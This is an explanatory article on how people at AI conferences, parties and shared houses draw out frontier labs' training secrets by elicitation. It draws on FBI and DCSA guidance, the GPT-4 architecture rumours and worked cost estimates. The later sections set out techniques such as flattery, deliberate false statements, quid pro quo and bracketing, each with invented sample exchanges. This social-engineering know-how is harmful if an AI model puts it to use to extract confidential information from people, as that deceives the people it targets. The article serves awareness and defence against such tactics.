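# How technical secrets are drawn out in conversation at AI conferences and social events

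## What is elicitation, and how does it differ from ordinary shop talk?

Elicitation is steering a conversation to get specific non-public information without the other person noticing the aim. The elicitor steers the conversation, and the target has the information. Intelligence officers learn the technique, as do many people who collect information on business rivals for a living. At frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, some of the most valuable knowledge can be stated in one sentence: which training method worked on a large model, or which one the team tried and dropped. Staff who know these things go to conferences and parties, where people often ask about their work.

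In this invented example, a researcher from a frontier lab stands beside her poster about filtering bad text out of language model training data. A visitor reads it and tells her it is the clearest poster in the row. He says his own group tried something similar but gave up because the benefit disappeared once the model got big. "You must have run into that too," he says. She answers, "No, it held up for us, once we stopped applying it to code." He nods, asks whether the coffee downstairs is any good, and leaves.

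Her poster covered only small models. From her reply, he learned that her employer has tried the filter on large ones, that it works there, and that it needs an exception for computer code. Whether he elicited this depends on his purpose, which she cannot tell from what he said. He may be a doctoral student whose experiment really did fail and who wants to know why, which is a proper use of a poster session. Or he may have come intending to find out whether her company's big models use the filter, and made up the failed experiment because people like to correct a wrong guess.

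The FBI's public brochure *Elicitation Techniques* defines elicitation as a conversation meant to collect information that is not readily available, without raising suspicion that anyone wants particular facts. The FBI calls it easy to disguise and deniable, and warns that a person "may never realize she was the target". The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at companies with classified contracts, defines it a little more strictly. DCSA's *Elicitation* describes "a structured method of communication" for extracting "predetermined information" from people who do not know they are targets.

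Both definitions require the elicitor to have a purpose before the conversation begins and to hide it. They differ slightly on whether the target must be unaware of what is happening: DCSA's definition requires it, while the FBI acknowledges that some attempts are obvious. The sensible reading is that an attempt the target recognizes is a failed attempt at elicitation. When elicitation succeeds, the target typically notices nothing to report, which makes the practice hard to count.

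Under either definition, a person can elicit information without being a spy. The FBI compares elicitation to planning a surprise party, where a friend has to learn someone's schedule and tastes without revealing why. A student who makes up a failed experiment to get a straight answer from a stranger has elicited that answer, whoever he works for. A spy's question isn't elicitation if he asks it only because he is bored.

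The information an elicitor wants may not be technical, either. According to NCIS, the US Navy's criminal investigative service, foreign intelligence services typically use these encounters to identify and assess people. In the FBI's main example, a stranger at a public function grumbles about his own job and asks someone how satisfied people are at their company. He may know where that person works and be looking for an unhappy employee.

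### Neighbouring methods

Interrogation is the easiest practice to distinguish from elicitation. The Intelligence Science Board's *Educing Information* (2006), a study of interrogation for the US intelligence community, groups elicitation, strategic debriefing and interrogation together because all three get information out of people. But a prisoner under interrogation and a willing source in a debriefing both know they are being questioned and roughly why, so they can refuse, lie or bargain. The target of elicitation has no reason to do any of these, because she thinks she is just chatting.

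Phishing also depends on deceit, and it often starts with a friendly message. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that a group the security company Proofpoint considers aligned with China impersonated a former White House official and an Anthropic employee in order to steal the logins of AI policy experts. Elicitation can happen in writing too, but an elicitor needs only an answer, while a phisher needs the victim to do something, such as type a password that opens files into a fake page. An elicitor therefore gets no more than the target knows and says. This limit matters for AI companies because a researcher can't recite the billions of numbers that make up a trained model but can easily explain a training trick.

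Unlike elicitation, bribery and recruitment depend on the target's knowing cooperation. *Elicitation and Recruitment*, a brochure from DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, defines recruitment as obtaining someone's cooperation in providing sensitive or classified information. A person who agrees becomes an agent. Money is the common tool, but the brochure also lists blackmail and appeals to ideology, ego or revenge. According to the brochure, the target probably realises that something dubious is going on by the time the offer comes. An engineer who takes cash for a description of her employer's training methods has chosen to sell that information, and the law and her employer will treat her accordingly. She has not made that choice if she only corrected a stranger's wrong guess.

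Romantic approaches are harder to classify. The target knows about the relationship but not its purpose, so a romance can be a long-running setting for elicitation. It can also be a trap that ends in blackmail. Frontier labs worry about both. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, describes OpenAI security briefings that use the old case of Russian operatives sending women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, and later trying other agents, female and male. The openings can be much milder. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), relaying the New York Times, describes a Google AI engineer who met a woman at a gym. She claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch. He reported her and later heard that she was most likely a spy. Nothing in the account before he reported her shows whether she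 was making a romantic approach, laying the groundwork for elicitation, or simply interested in him.

One of these methods can also lead to another. The Defense Security Service names three things an intelligence officer ultimately wants from elicitation. The first is the information itself, collected in pieces until a foreign organisation can replicate the technology. The second is enough knowledge of the target to tempt her into giving more. The third is a sense of how willing she is to talk about sensitive matters and whether she would make a suitable recruit. So elicitation can succeed even if the target reveals no secrets. If the researcher at the poster had said nothing about large models but had complained about her manager for five minutes, an intelligence officer might still have learned something useful about her.

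### Who does it

The FBI says that foreign intelligence officers and collectors of competitive business intelligence, who gather information on rival firms, are often trained in elicitation. Both groups are a concern for AI companies. The New York Times investigation that IANS summarised attributes the threat to China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. Dorfman and Cadell (2026), in *China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley*, add that US allies such as France and Israel have also been active in Silicon Valley. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that when Anthropic went public in November 2026, its filing warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff.

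An intelligence officer may want a fact, a recruit or both, can spend years on it, and will usually lie about who he works for. A competitor's researcher normally wants something narrower, such as whether a method is worth three months of her team's time, and her badge probably shows her real name and employer. She may still be eliciting, because elicitation is defined by its concealed purpose, and she can be honest about who she is while hiding which of her ten questions she came to ask.

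Market researchers and investors belong in the same middle ground. A market researcher gathers many small answers and sells the pattern they form. An investor may want to know which lab is pulling ahead, or whether someone who has tried the same thing as a start-up believes its central claim. Both usually introduce themselves, but they have a reason not to reveal which answers are worth money to them, because a target who knew might stop talking.

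Journalists differ in that they intend to publish what they learn. A reporter who gives her name and outlet and says what the story is about has hidden nothing, however skilfully she asks, and the other person can decline to answer. If she lets a researcher at the bar mistake her for another engineer, that is elicitation, even if the public interest sometimes justifies it.

### Where the talk happens

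Lectures are only a small part of an AI conference. NeurIPS, a yearly machine learning conference, is the biggest academic gathering in the field. In *My trip to NeurIPS 2025*, a first-time attendee describes 29,000 participants, fully booked social events and a constant sense of being at the centre of things. According to NeurIPS (2026), the 2026 meeting runs in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris.

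Researchers present much of their science at poster sessions, where they stand beside a large printed summary of a paper for a few hours while strangers walk up, read and ask questions. NeurIPS streams its invited talks and tutorials and later posts recordings, but in 2025 it held poster sessions in person only and didn't stream them or the socials. So the only record of what a presenter says beyond her poster is normally the memory of whoever heard it.

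An exhibition hall near the posters holds company booths. The same first-time attendee was surprised by how openly companies used them to recruit, with puzzles, snacks, free coffee and robots to draw people in. About half the exhibitors were finance firms, and the rest were frontier labs, start-ups and science ventures. A recruiter's job at a booth includes asking visitors what they have worked on and what they are good at.

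In the evening the conference spreads into the city. Some gatherings are official. NeurIPS (2025) accepted eight socials for its San Diego meeting and described them as "vital spaces for connection and dialogue" beyond the technical programme. Many more are private, and their invitations give a fair idea of the mood:

- A welcome party, listed in San Diego Tech Scene's *Level Up with Together AI + NVIDIA*, offered arcade games and the chance to "talk shop" with the research team of Together AI, a company that runs AI models in the cloud.
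- The AI Collective's *NeurIPS 2025 After-Hours* promised to bring together researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia, Amazon and Apple to discuss the latest in generative AI.
- DTC, Mayfield & Mission Street Capital held an invitation-only dinner for AI researchers, founders and "a few investors", aimed partly at researchers curious about starting a company. Twenty-four people went.
- GMI Cloud's *NeurIPS Speakeasy at Raised by Wolves* offered leading researchers "intimate conversations" in a cocktail bar, with unlimited free drinks.

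DCSA warns that an elicitor will often try to meet the target away from work, where she relaxes and thinks less about security, and where alcohol may help. Nearly every conference party fits this description. The hosts have ordinary reasons for throwing these parties, such as hiring people, selling computing time or finding the next founder, and nothing in these invitations suggests otherwise. But an elicitor can still use a party that a sponsor has organized for those reasons.

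Between conferences, the talk continues at meetups and in shared houses. Meetups are informal evening gatherings that may be open to anyone who signs up. In San Francisco and a few other cities, AI researchers rent houses together, sometimes with people from rival labs, and friends of friends come to dinner. Conference-goers also rent houses together for a week to save money. Unlike a poster session, a midnight conversation in the kitchen doesn't remind people that they are at work.

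### Why one question proves so little

An elicitor would ask the same questions as everybody else, partly because published work is out of date. A paper is often about half a year old by the time it reaches NeurIPS, as the first-time attendee remarked, and half a year is a long time in AI. Anyone who wants to know the current state of the field has to ask presenters what they are doing now, which is the part they haven't published. Doctoral students deciding where to apply also ask about job satisfaction, as the stranger in the FBI's account does.

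Official warning signs can also fit ordinary shop talk. The SECURE Center's *What are elicitation attempts?* (2025), a guidance sheet for travelling researchers, advises caution with people who are overly eager and probe for specifics about unpublished work. The advice is reasonable, but a good graduate student may behave the same way. According to IANS's summary of a New York Times report, advice to staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google this year included avoiding strangers at industry events, though many people attend those events to meet strangers.

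A single pointed question about unpublished work is weak evidence of elicitation, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 1,000 people talk to a lab's staff during a conference week and that 10 of them are elicitors, which may well be far too many. All 10 ask such a question, but so do 330 of the others, a third of them, because they are curious. Only about 3% of the 340 people who ask are elicitors, so a staff member who treats the question as proof of bad intent will be wrong about 97% of the time and will insult many potential colleagues.

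A sign that innocent people rarely show is much more informative. Suppose 5 of the 10 elicitors give two different accounts of where they work, and so do 5 of the other 990 people, because they have just changed jobs or had a few drinks. Someone who gives two accounts then has a one in two chance of being an elicitor. But such signs seldom appear within a single conversation. The visitor who praised the poster gave the presenter nothing to check. If he told her that his group's experiment had failed on a large model, and an hour later told her colleague that he had never trained one, neither of them would notice the contradiction unless they compared notes. DCSA asks employees with security clearances to report any suspicious conversation for a similar reason. Elicitation is hard for the person being questioned to recognise, and specialists who see the reports can judge whether there is anything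 to worry about.

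## What can a conversation give away about how a model is trained?

The researcher at the poster gave away a result from her employer's large models in thirteen words, but she couldn't have recited a model itself. The numbers that make up a leading model today, called weights or parameters, probably fill several terabytes, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Reading a trillion numbers aloud at one a second would take about 32,000 years. It would also be impossible to recite a training dataset of several trillion words, or the code that keeps thousands of chips working together.

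Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, told the senators that algorithmic secrets are much more compact. They include the design of a model, the steps of its training, practical know-how and new research ideas. They often amount to a few sentences, perhaps only one, which is short enough to send to a colleague in a message or mention to a stranger in conversation. In 2023 an intruder took information of this sort from OpenAI's internal communication channels.

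### Secrets short enough to say

The remarks in this table are invented. None of them would sound odd at a party.

| What the lab knows | Invented remark | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: the overall design of the model | "Only a small part of the network works on each word." | Build that design first instead of comparing several |
| Data mixture: the shares of web pages, code, books and other text that the model learns from | "A third of it is code now." | Copy the proportions and skip many trials on small models |
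| Token count: the amount of training text, measured in word-pieces called tokens | "We stopped at 20 trillion." | Estimate what the training cost and whether its own models need more text |
| Reinforcement learning set-up: the tasks a model practises on and the way the lab scores its attempts | "Scoring only the final answer worked better." | Build similar tasks and score them the same way |
| Failed experiments | "We gave up on that once the model got big." | Cancel its own attempt |
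| Schedules | "I'll have a life again when the run ends in March." | Bring its own launch forward |
| Who works on what | "Half the data team has moved to robotics." | Guess the next product and decide whom to hire |

Failed experiments are probably the easiest of these to let slip. An engineer who would never describe a working method may complain about one that wasted months of her time, because a failure doesn't feel like something she has to protect. Researchers seldom publish their failures, so a rival has few other ways to learn of them.

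Information about a training schedule can be useful to competitors for months. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI finished the first and largest stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. A competitor who heard about this at the time would have had half a year's warning.

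A researcher's name can be more useful to a rival than a single technical fact, because a rival who hires that person can learn many other facts. Toner notes that researchers who change jobs frequently carry algorithmic secrets between companies and between countries. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes two such moves in one week of June. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures with AI, said he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. Famous researchers are easy to find, but a rival has more trouble finding the unknown engineer who made a particular method work. A colleague might name that engineer over dinner as a compliment.

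A researcher can say in a sentence that a training method works, but getting it to work may take know-how that she built up over months of practice and couldn't put into words. One researcher told the Wall Street Journal that the best people in the field share "tribal knowledge", which the newspaper called almost impossible to replicate. A rival therefore tends to learn from a short conversation which method to pursue, but still has to work out how to make it work.

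### How the labs stopped publishing

A few years ago, much of this wasn't worth drawing out in conversation because anyone could read it. Google's researchers, for example, published the transformer, where competitors could use it. But in February 2023 Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told his staff to hold off on sharing their work with the outside world, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the technology forum Slashdot (2023).

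OpenAI went further a month later. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's exam results at length and confirms that GPT-4 is a transformer trained on public and licensed data, then refined with human feedback. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, the make-up of the dataset or the training method.

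By April 2025 DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists relayed in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One of them could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. Such an embargo leaves researchers with a finished result, often one they are proud of, that they are not allowed to discuss for six months. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came late.

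Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere scored AI developers on 100 points of disclosure, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average fell partly because the team made several criteria stricter in 2025 and added four companies, two of which tied for the lowest score. The specific gaps in disclosure are better evidence of secrecy than the average. Amazon, Google, OpenAI, xAI and two smaller developers earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size and architecture. Companies were also especially secretive about training data and training computation, according to the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

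A doctoral student, or anyone else, who wants to know how much code a leading model was trained on can no longer look it up and has to ask someone.

### What a complaint about failures is worth

Learning which methods don't work can save a rival money, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the rival has read about eight methods for making a model better at long tasks. Exactly one works on large models, and the rival has no reason to favour any of them. It tests one method at a time, at a cost of $5 million per test, and stops when it finds the one that works.

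The right method is equally likely to come up anywhere from first to eighth, so the average number of tests is (1 + 2 + … + 8) ÷ 8, or 4.5. At $5 million per test, the expected cost is $22.5 million. If an engineer from another lab mentions over a drink that her team wasted months on four of the eight, only four methods are left to test. The average drops to (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 4, or 2.5 tests, and the expected cost to $12.5 million.

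Her complaint about what failed has saved the company $10 million on average, although she described nothing that works. That is more than half of the $17.5 million it would have saved if she had named the right method, which it would have spent $5 million on one test to confirm.

The result depends on some generous assumptions. In practice, a test can give a misleading result, and a method that fails at one lab may work at another with different data. If there is a one in five chance that the right method is among the four she dismissed, perhaps because her team made a mistake, the company should still test the other four first, but its expected cost rises to $16.5 million and the remark saves $6 million. If two of the eight methods work, the expected cost without her remark is only $15 million, and a correct remark about four failures saves a little under $7 million.

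Time may matter more than money. If each test takes three weeks, running two fewer tests on average saves six weeks. A company in a hurry would test all eight methods at once, which would cost $40 million, and the engineer's remark would reduce that to $20 million.

### How harmless fragments combine

In the simple version of this example, each failure the company can cross off saves it $2.5 million. If four engineers each mention one failure at a different party, together they save the company as much as the engineer who complained about all four failures, even though none of the four engineers said much about work.

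Listeners can also combine fragments to work out a fact that nobody mentioned. In another invented case, an engineer complains that a training run has tied up 20,000 chips for ten weeks. The chip's advertised speed is 10¹⁵ operations a second, and outsiders know that large training runs reach perhaps 40% of the advertised speed. Ten weeks is about 6 million seconds, so the run took roughly 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a listener who also knows the model's parameter count can estimate how many tokens it was trained on.

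At another party, one of her colleagues mentions that the model uses 400 billion parameters for each token. The elicitor divides the number of operations by six and then by 400 billion, and gets about 20 trillion tokens. That is roughly how much text the lab trained on, though neither engineer said anything about text. The estimate would be 15 trillion if the chips ran at 30% of their advertised speed, but even a rough figure may be close enough for a rival to decide whether its own dataset is too small.

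It is hard to judge a remark by itself. The first engineer was talking about her workload and the second about the model's design. Whether either remark was harmless depended on what the listener had already heard, which neither engineer could know.

### The GPT-4 rumours

The best-documented case of training details spreading by word of mouth began three months after OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4. On 19 June 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's Bing AI, hinted at the model's design, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed*. The next day George Hotz, founder of a self-driving start-up, said that GPT-4 was a "mixture of experts" made up of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. In this design, a small program sends each token to only a few of the experts, which makes a very large model cheaper to run.

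Soumith Chintala then wrote that he might have heard the same. He was a founder of PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use, and worked at Meta, an OpenAI competitor. He guessed that such information is "passed around but no one wants to say it out loud", according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

Three weeks later, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) gave paying subscribers a much fuller account, gathered "from many sources", and the details soon leaked. According to The Decoder's summary, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 16 experts of about 111 billion each, and used two experts at a time. It was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, at a cost of around $63 million.

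The two accounts give almost the same total number of parameters but divide it differently. The first describes eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total, and the second describes sixteen of 111 billion, or 1.78 trillion. Perhaps somebody remembered the total and got the number of experts wrong. A rival who copied the design from the first rumour might have built a model with the wrong number and size of experts.

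These figures have been only partly confirmed. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told an audience that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, according to AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024). His slide called the model "GPT-MoE", short for mixture of experts, without naming GPT-4, and OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the earlier figures, as Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* points out. Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI trains on, so Huang was in a position to know, but he may have been repeating a number already well known in the industry. The size and general design are probably right. The figures of 13 trillion tokens and $63 million are much less well supported, since Huang mentioned only "several trillion" tokens and AIwire's account doesn't give the cost.

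The idea was nearly 30 years old, and Google had already published a language model built on it. The new information in the rumours was that OpenAI had chosen this design for its biggest model. The company with eight candidate methods would value knowing that. Patel and Wong argued that OpenAI kept the architecture closed because others could replicate it.

None of these accounts shows how the details first got out. Someone may have elicited them, or an employee may have told a friend. But facts that OpenAI refused to publish in March had reached a Meta researcher and the founder of an unrelated start-up by June.

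### Gossip between the labs

*Mark Zuckerberg's Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach* (Dow Jones, 2025), which also ran in The Wall Street Journal in June 2025, describes the social ties through which such facts can spread. The people on Meta's list of researchers to hire from its rivals all know one another, and their loyalty to each other "transcends companies". Rival researchers have shared houses in San Francisco, where they discussed papers and looked for hints of the next breakthrough.

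The article also describes how the labs guard their offices. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI work on separate floors with restricted access, often with the blinds drawn. Safe Superintelligence, another AI developer, asks job candidates to leave their phones in a container that blocks signals. These measures do little to prevent leaks in conversations between housemates.

Still, the Journal article is limited evidence of leaking. Housemates in the same profession have many chances to tell each other secrets, but the article gives no example of anyone doing so. The housemates it describes were discussing papers, which are public, and the researchers who were "trading intel" were discussing Meta's job offers and who else might accept one.

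Shlegeris's account is closer to first-hand testimony. He writes that he often gets "great gossip" about one AI company by talking to friends at another, and that some companies are good at keeping track of rumours about their competitors. The researchers he knows through AI safety work usually tell him only what their employers would approve of. Others occasionally volunteer what look to him like leaks of important proprietary information. He doesn't say what they revealed, and he is one unusually well-connected person. But by his account he didn't have to trick anyone, which suggests that an elicitor with the right friends might not need much technique.

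### What are the secrets worth?

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that China could get American labs' key secrets without a dramatic spying operation: "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows". He argued that having these secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger.

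His estimate rests on the pace of research. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year (roughly a factor of three), or tenfold over two years. A country that missed two years of discoveries would therefore need ten times as much computing power to keep up. Aschenbrenner expected the leading American labs, which had stopped publishing their advances, to pull years ahead of everyone else unless their secrets leaked. He also thought the labs could stop the leaks, because some trading firms manage to keep their secrets. Staff at those firms had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage.

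Shlegeris doubts that AI companies have "that much secret sauce". His main evidence is that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. He guesses that working inside a lab would help him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Unlike Aschenbrenner, he was estimating the benefit to his own work on making AI safer. A rival company would care more about costs and speed.

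Shlegeris does list exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic knew the best way to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more training text before DeepMind published the rule under the name Chinchilla. OpenAI also had an early lead in using reinforcement learning to train models that reason step by step before they answer, and kept the first such model secret for about ten months. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the method. If so, its staff may not have realized they were guarding one of the most valuable facts in the industry. An engineer who assumes that everyone already knows something can make the same mistake.

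Shlegeris describes a small gap between open and closed models, which fits his view better than that of Aschenbrenner, who expected a wide one. Toner also told the senators in April 2026 that Chinese companies can follow American ones quickly, and some of the best-known Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, release open-weight models. At Aschenbrenner's own rate of progress, two years of discoveries equal a tenfold advantage in computing power, so a six-month lead would equal not quite twice the computing power.

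But a small gap could have several causes. Open-weight developers may be close behind because the labs have few secrets, or because the secrets leak within weeks, as Aschenbrenner feared. They may also be training their models on the closed models' answers, a practice called distillation. Shlegeris concedes that distillation probably makes open-weight developers look closer in technique than they are. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and warns against assuming that they advance only by theft, because their engineers are inventive. Comparisons of public models also leave out whatever the labs have built but not yet released.

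How quickly competitors catch up is better evidence of how long a secret lasts than of how valuable it is until then. If they catch up within months, last year's data mixture is mostly out of date, and an engineer who chats about it does little harm. She could do more harm by mentioning a method her team dropped last week, because a rival may be about to spend $5 million testing it and could save that money.

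## How do the catalogued techniques work?

The FBI's brochure lists 21 techniques that might lead an engineer to mention, for example, a method her team abandoned last week. Most entries are a sentence or two long, with a sample remark about a topic such as sensors or a defence contract. The FBI had posted the list on its website by 2015 and gives no source or earlier version.

Later American guidance repeats much of the FBI's list. DCSA's 2021 leaflet has ten techniques, eight of them under nearly the same names, and its description of sham surveys matches the FBI's almost word for word. The SECURE Center's 2025 sheet for travelling researchers names a handful of techniques, such as flattery, leading questions and building rapport, without explaining them, and links to the other two documents. The agreement between the three therefore doesn't amount to three independent findings. All three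 offer advice based on the experience of people who work in the field, and none gives figures for how often collectors use a technique or how often it works.

Some of the methods are much older than the brochure. Hanns Scharff questioned captured Allied pilots for the German air force during the Second World War. He described his approach in a 1950 magazine essay called "Without Torture", and American officers had him lecture at the Pentagon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI gets an unexpected lesson from a former interrogator for the Nazis* (2016). He made false remarks for prisoners to correct and appeared to know everything already, and both methods are also in the FBI's list. The FBI may have got them through him or from another source.

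According to the FBI, elicitors exploit ten natural tendencies:

- wanting to be polite and helpful, even to strangers
- wanting to seem well informed, especially about one's own profession
- wanting to feel appreciated and part of something important
- saying more, or showing off, in response to praise
- gossiping
- correcting other people
- underestimating what a piece of information is worth
- assuming that other people are honest
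- giving a truthful answer to a question that seems honest
- wanting to win someone over to one's own opinion

DCSA's list of seven such tendencies adds the wish to seem competent, the habit of complaining, empathy, and indiscretion when emotions run high. Most of these are good qualities in a scientist, or at least harmless ones. The urge to correct mistakes about her own experiment, for example, helps a presenter explain her poster well.

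### Flattery

The FBI's example of flattery is "I bet you were the key person in designing this new product." The remark praises the product but also contains a guess about who designed it, which an engineer can hardly avoid addressing in her reply. She may accept the credit and naturally go on to explain what made the work difficult, or decline it and feel she should say who deserves it. DCSA likewise notes that some people respond to praise by bragging and others by crediting their colleagues, and that both are then talking about the subject that interests the elicitor.

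In an invented example, a visitor to a company's booth tells an engineer that her employer's model is the only one that can read a long contract without losing track, and that she must be the person who fixed it. "Oh, no," she says. "That was Ingrid's team. I only built the tests." From this modest correction, the visitor learns that the company has a team working on long documents, that Ingrid runs it, and that they measure progress with their own tests. If he works for a rival, he also knows whom to contact.

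The engineer might notice that he praised her for a role he had no reason to think she played. Most admirers praise something they have seen, such as a paper or a talk. But this is only a weak sign, because many sincere people make the same clumsy guess.

Flattery is also imprecise. The elicitor can choose the subject but has little control over what the researcher says about it. She may spend ten minutes on material that is already published, or just say thank you. Well-known researchers hear praise all day at a conference, and lavish compliments make some people uncomfortable, which may be why DCSA's own example is mild: "Boy that thing is really cool."

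### The deliberate false statement

An elicitor can also say something wrong, hoping the target will correct it. The FBI's example is a remark that everybody knows some process won't work and that the project "will never get off the ground". The visitor who told the poster presenter that his filter had stopped helping on large models may have been using this technique.

To use the technique well, the elicitor has to start with the fact he wants and find a false claim whose correction would include it. He makes the claim casually, so that the target can disagree without starting an argument. She knows the subject well and notices the mistake. A bare "no" would sound rude, so she explains why the claim is wrong, which gives him the fact without his having asked a question.

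Scharff's best-known story shows how much the choice of mistake matters. Tracer rounds are bullets that burn brightly so that a pilot can see where he is shooting. German commanders wanted to know why some American tracers were white while others were red. Scharff suggested to a captured pilot that American industry must have run out of the chemicals for the red ones. The pilot told him there was no shortage and that white tracers meant a plane was running out of ammunition. A German pilot who knew this could tell when the American in front of him was nearly defenceless.

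Scharff's claim of a shortage belittled American industry, which gave the pilot a reason to object. The easiest way to show that there was no shortage was to explain what the white tracers were for. He might have shrugged off a claim about paint or suppliers. He probably also thought of the tracers' purpose as a trivial fact about his own equipment, useful only in the cockpit.

The story comes from Scharff himself. The Los Angeles Times takes it from his writing and from what he told his biographer, Raymond Toliver, and Pacific Standard's *The Nazi Interrogator Who Revealed the Value of Kindness* cites Toliver's book. Neither article names the pilot or gives his side, and they differ on whether the colour was in the flash or the smoke. Scharff also wrote that he got useful information from all but about 20 of the more than 500 airmen he questioned, but nobody else seems to have measured his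 success rate. The tracer story illustrates the technique well but is poor evidence of how often it works.

Scharff's interrogations also differ from a party conversation because the pilot knew he was talking to an enemy interrogator. Scharff hid which remark mattered. One of his prisoners, the American colonel Hubert Zemke, was sure afterwards that Scharff had extracted something from him but hadn't "the slightest idea what", as *The Scharff Technique* quotes him.

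At an AI conference, the false claim could come from somebody else's paper. DCSA warns that citing other people's research works particularly well on a target who knows the field. In an invented example, a man at a dinner says a paper proved that nobody can train a large model using very low-precision numbers, a method that would make training much cheaper. The engineer opposite him replies, "That's only if you do it everywhere. You have to leave the last few layers alone." He now knows that her lab has probably got the method to work, and that the last few layers have to stay at higher precision.

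She might notice how easily he gives up. Someone who really believed the paper would probably argue, or at least want to know why its results were different, whereas an elicitor who has his answer has a reason to move on. The visitor at the poster nodded and asked about the coffee. (A shy student who has just been wrong in front of a stranger might do that too.)

A false statement can fail because it shows that the speaker doesn't know the truth. *Eliciting Information from Sources and Suspects* (May, 2017) reports that people overestimated an interviewer's knowledge more when he made correct claims than when he made incorrect ones. In experiments described in *Eliciting human intelligence* (Oleszkiewicz, 2016), correct claims also drew out more new information than a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. The people in those experiments had reasons to hold some things back, so an engineer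 at dinner who wants to be helpful may behave differently. But she too can decide not to correct a competitor's false statement, and if she says nothing, he can't tell whether she agrees with him.

### Quid pro quo

People who are told something in confidence often feel they should share something in return. In the FBI's example, a man says his company's infrared sensors are accurate only 80% of the time at a certain distance, and asks whether the other company's are any better. DCSA gives "I shouldn't tell you this but" as an example of an opening line, and explains that the elicitor wants the target to feel obliged to return the favour.

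The elicitor's disclosure also determines what would be a fair return. If he tells a researcher his failure rate, the equivalent reply is her own failure rate, in the same units and about as exact. Because he has admitted a weakness, she may feel unkind if she says nothing.

Large training runs stop when a chip fails, and engineers restart them from the last saved copy of the model. In this invented exchange, a man at a party tells an engineer that he probably shouldn't say so, but his company loses a fifth of its computing time to crashes. He asks whether it's that bad for her. "It used to be," she says. "It's more like 5% now that we save to the neighbouring machines instead of to disk." He asked only whether her crashes were as bad as his, but she also told him the current figure and how her company had lowered it.

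The elicitor's own figure may have been false, months out of date, or already published by his company, and the engineer can't check it at a party. An elicitor who makes things up can offer as many confidences as he likes, while an honest engineer has to reveal real information for each answer she gets.

The most noticeable sign is a secret shared too early. A man who met an employee ten minutes ago tells her something that could get him into trouble at work, then asks about exactly the same thing at her company. People who are unhappy or have had a lot to drink also do this.

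If the elicitor's information is genuine, he risks giving away his employer's secret for nothing, since she may simply sympathize and leave. The offer also fails if she has no comparable problem, or if what he confides is so startling that she begins to wonder why he is telling her.

### Bracketing

In bracketing, the elicitor offers a low figure and a high one, and the target only has to say where the true figure lies. This is easier to answer than a request for an exact figure, and an engineer would probably be on her guard if a stranger asked exactly how many tokens were in her company's training data. In the FBI's example, the elicitor guesses "between five and 15 dollars" and the target replies, "Probably around seven dollars." In DCSA's, the elicitor asks whether a piece of equipment has a range of between 10 and 15 kilometres, and the target answers that it is at the high end, or a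 little more.

The two figures make the number seem partly known already. They also let her respond without saying the number, so she can feel she has kept it to herself. If the elicitor's range is wrong, she may want to correct it.

We can calculate how much a listener learns from such an answer, here using invented figures. Suppose he believes that a lab trained its model on between 10 and 160 trillion tokens. That range covers four doublings: 10 to 20, 20 to 40, 40 to 80, and 80 to 160. He has no reason to prefer any of them, so he gives each a one in four chance. He tells an engineer from the lab, "I'd guess you're between 20 and 80," and she replies, "The low end."

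That leaves 20 to 40 trillion. The usual unit for such a gain in information is the bit, and each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Going from four ranges to one takes two halvings (log₂ 4 = 2), so he learned two bits from her three words.

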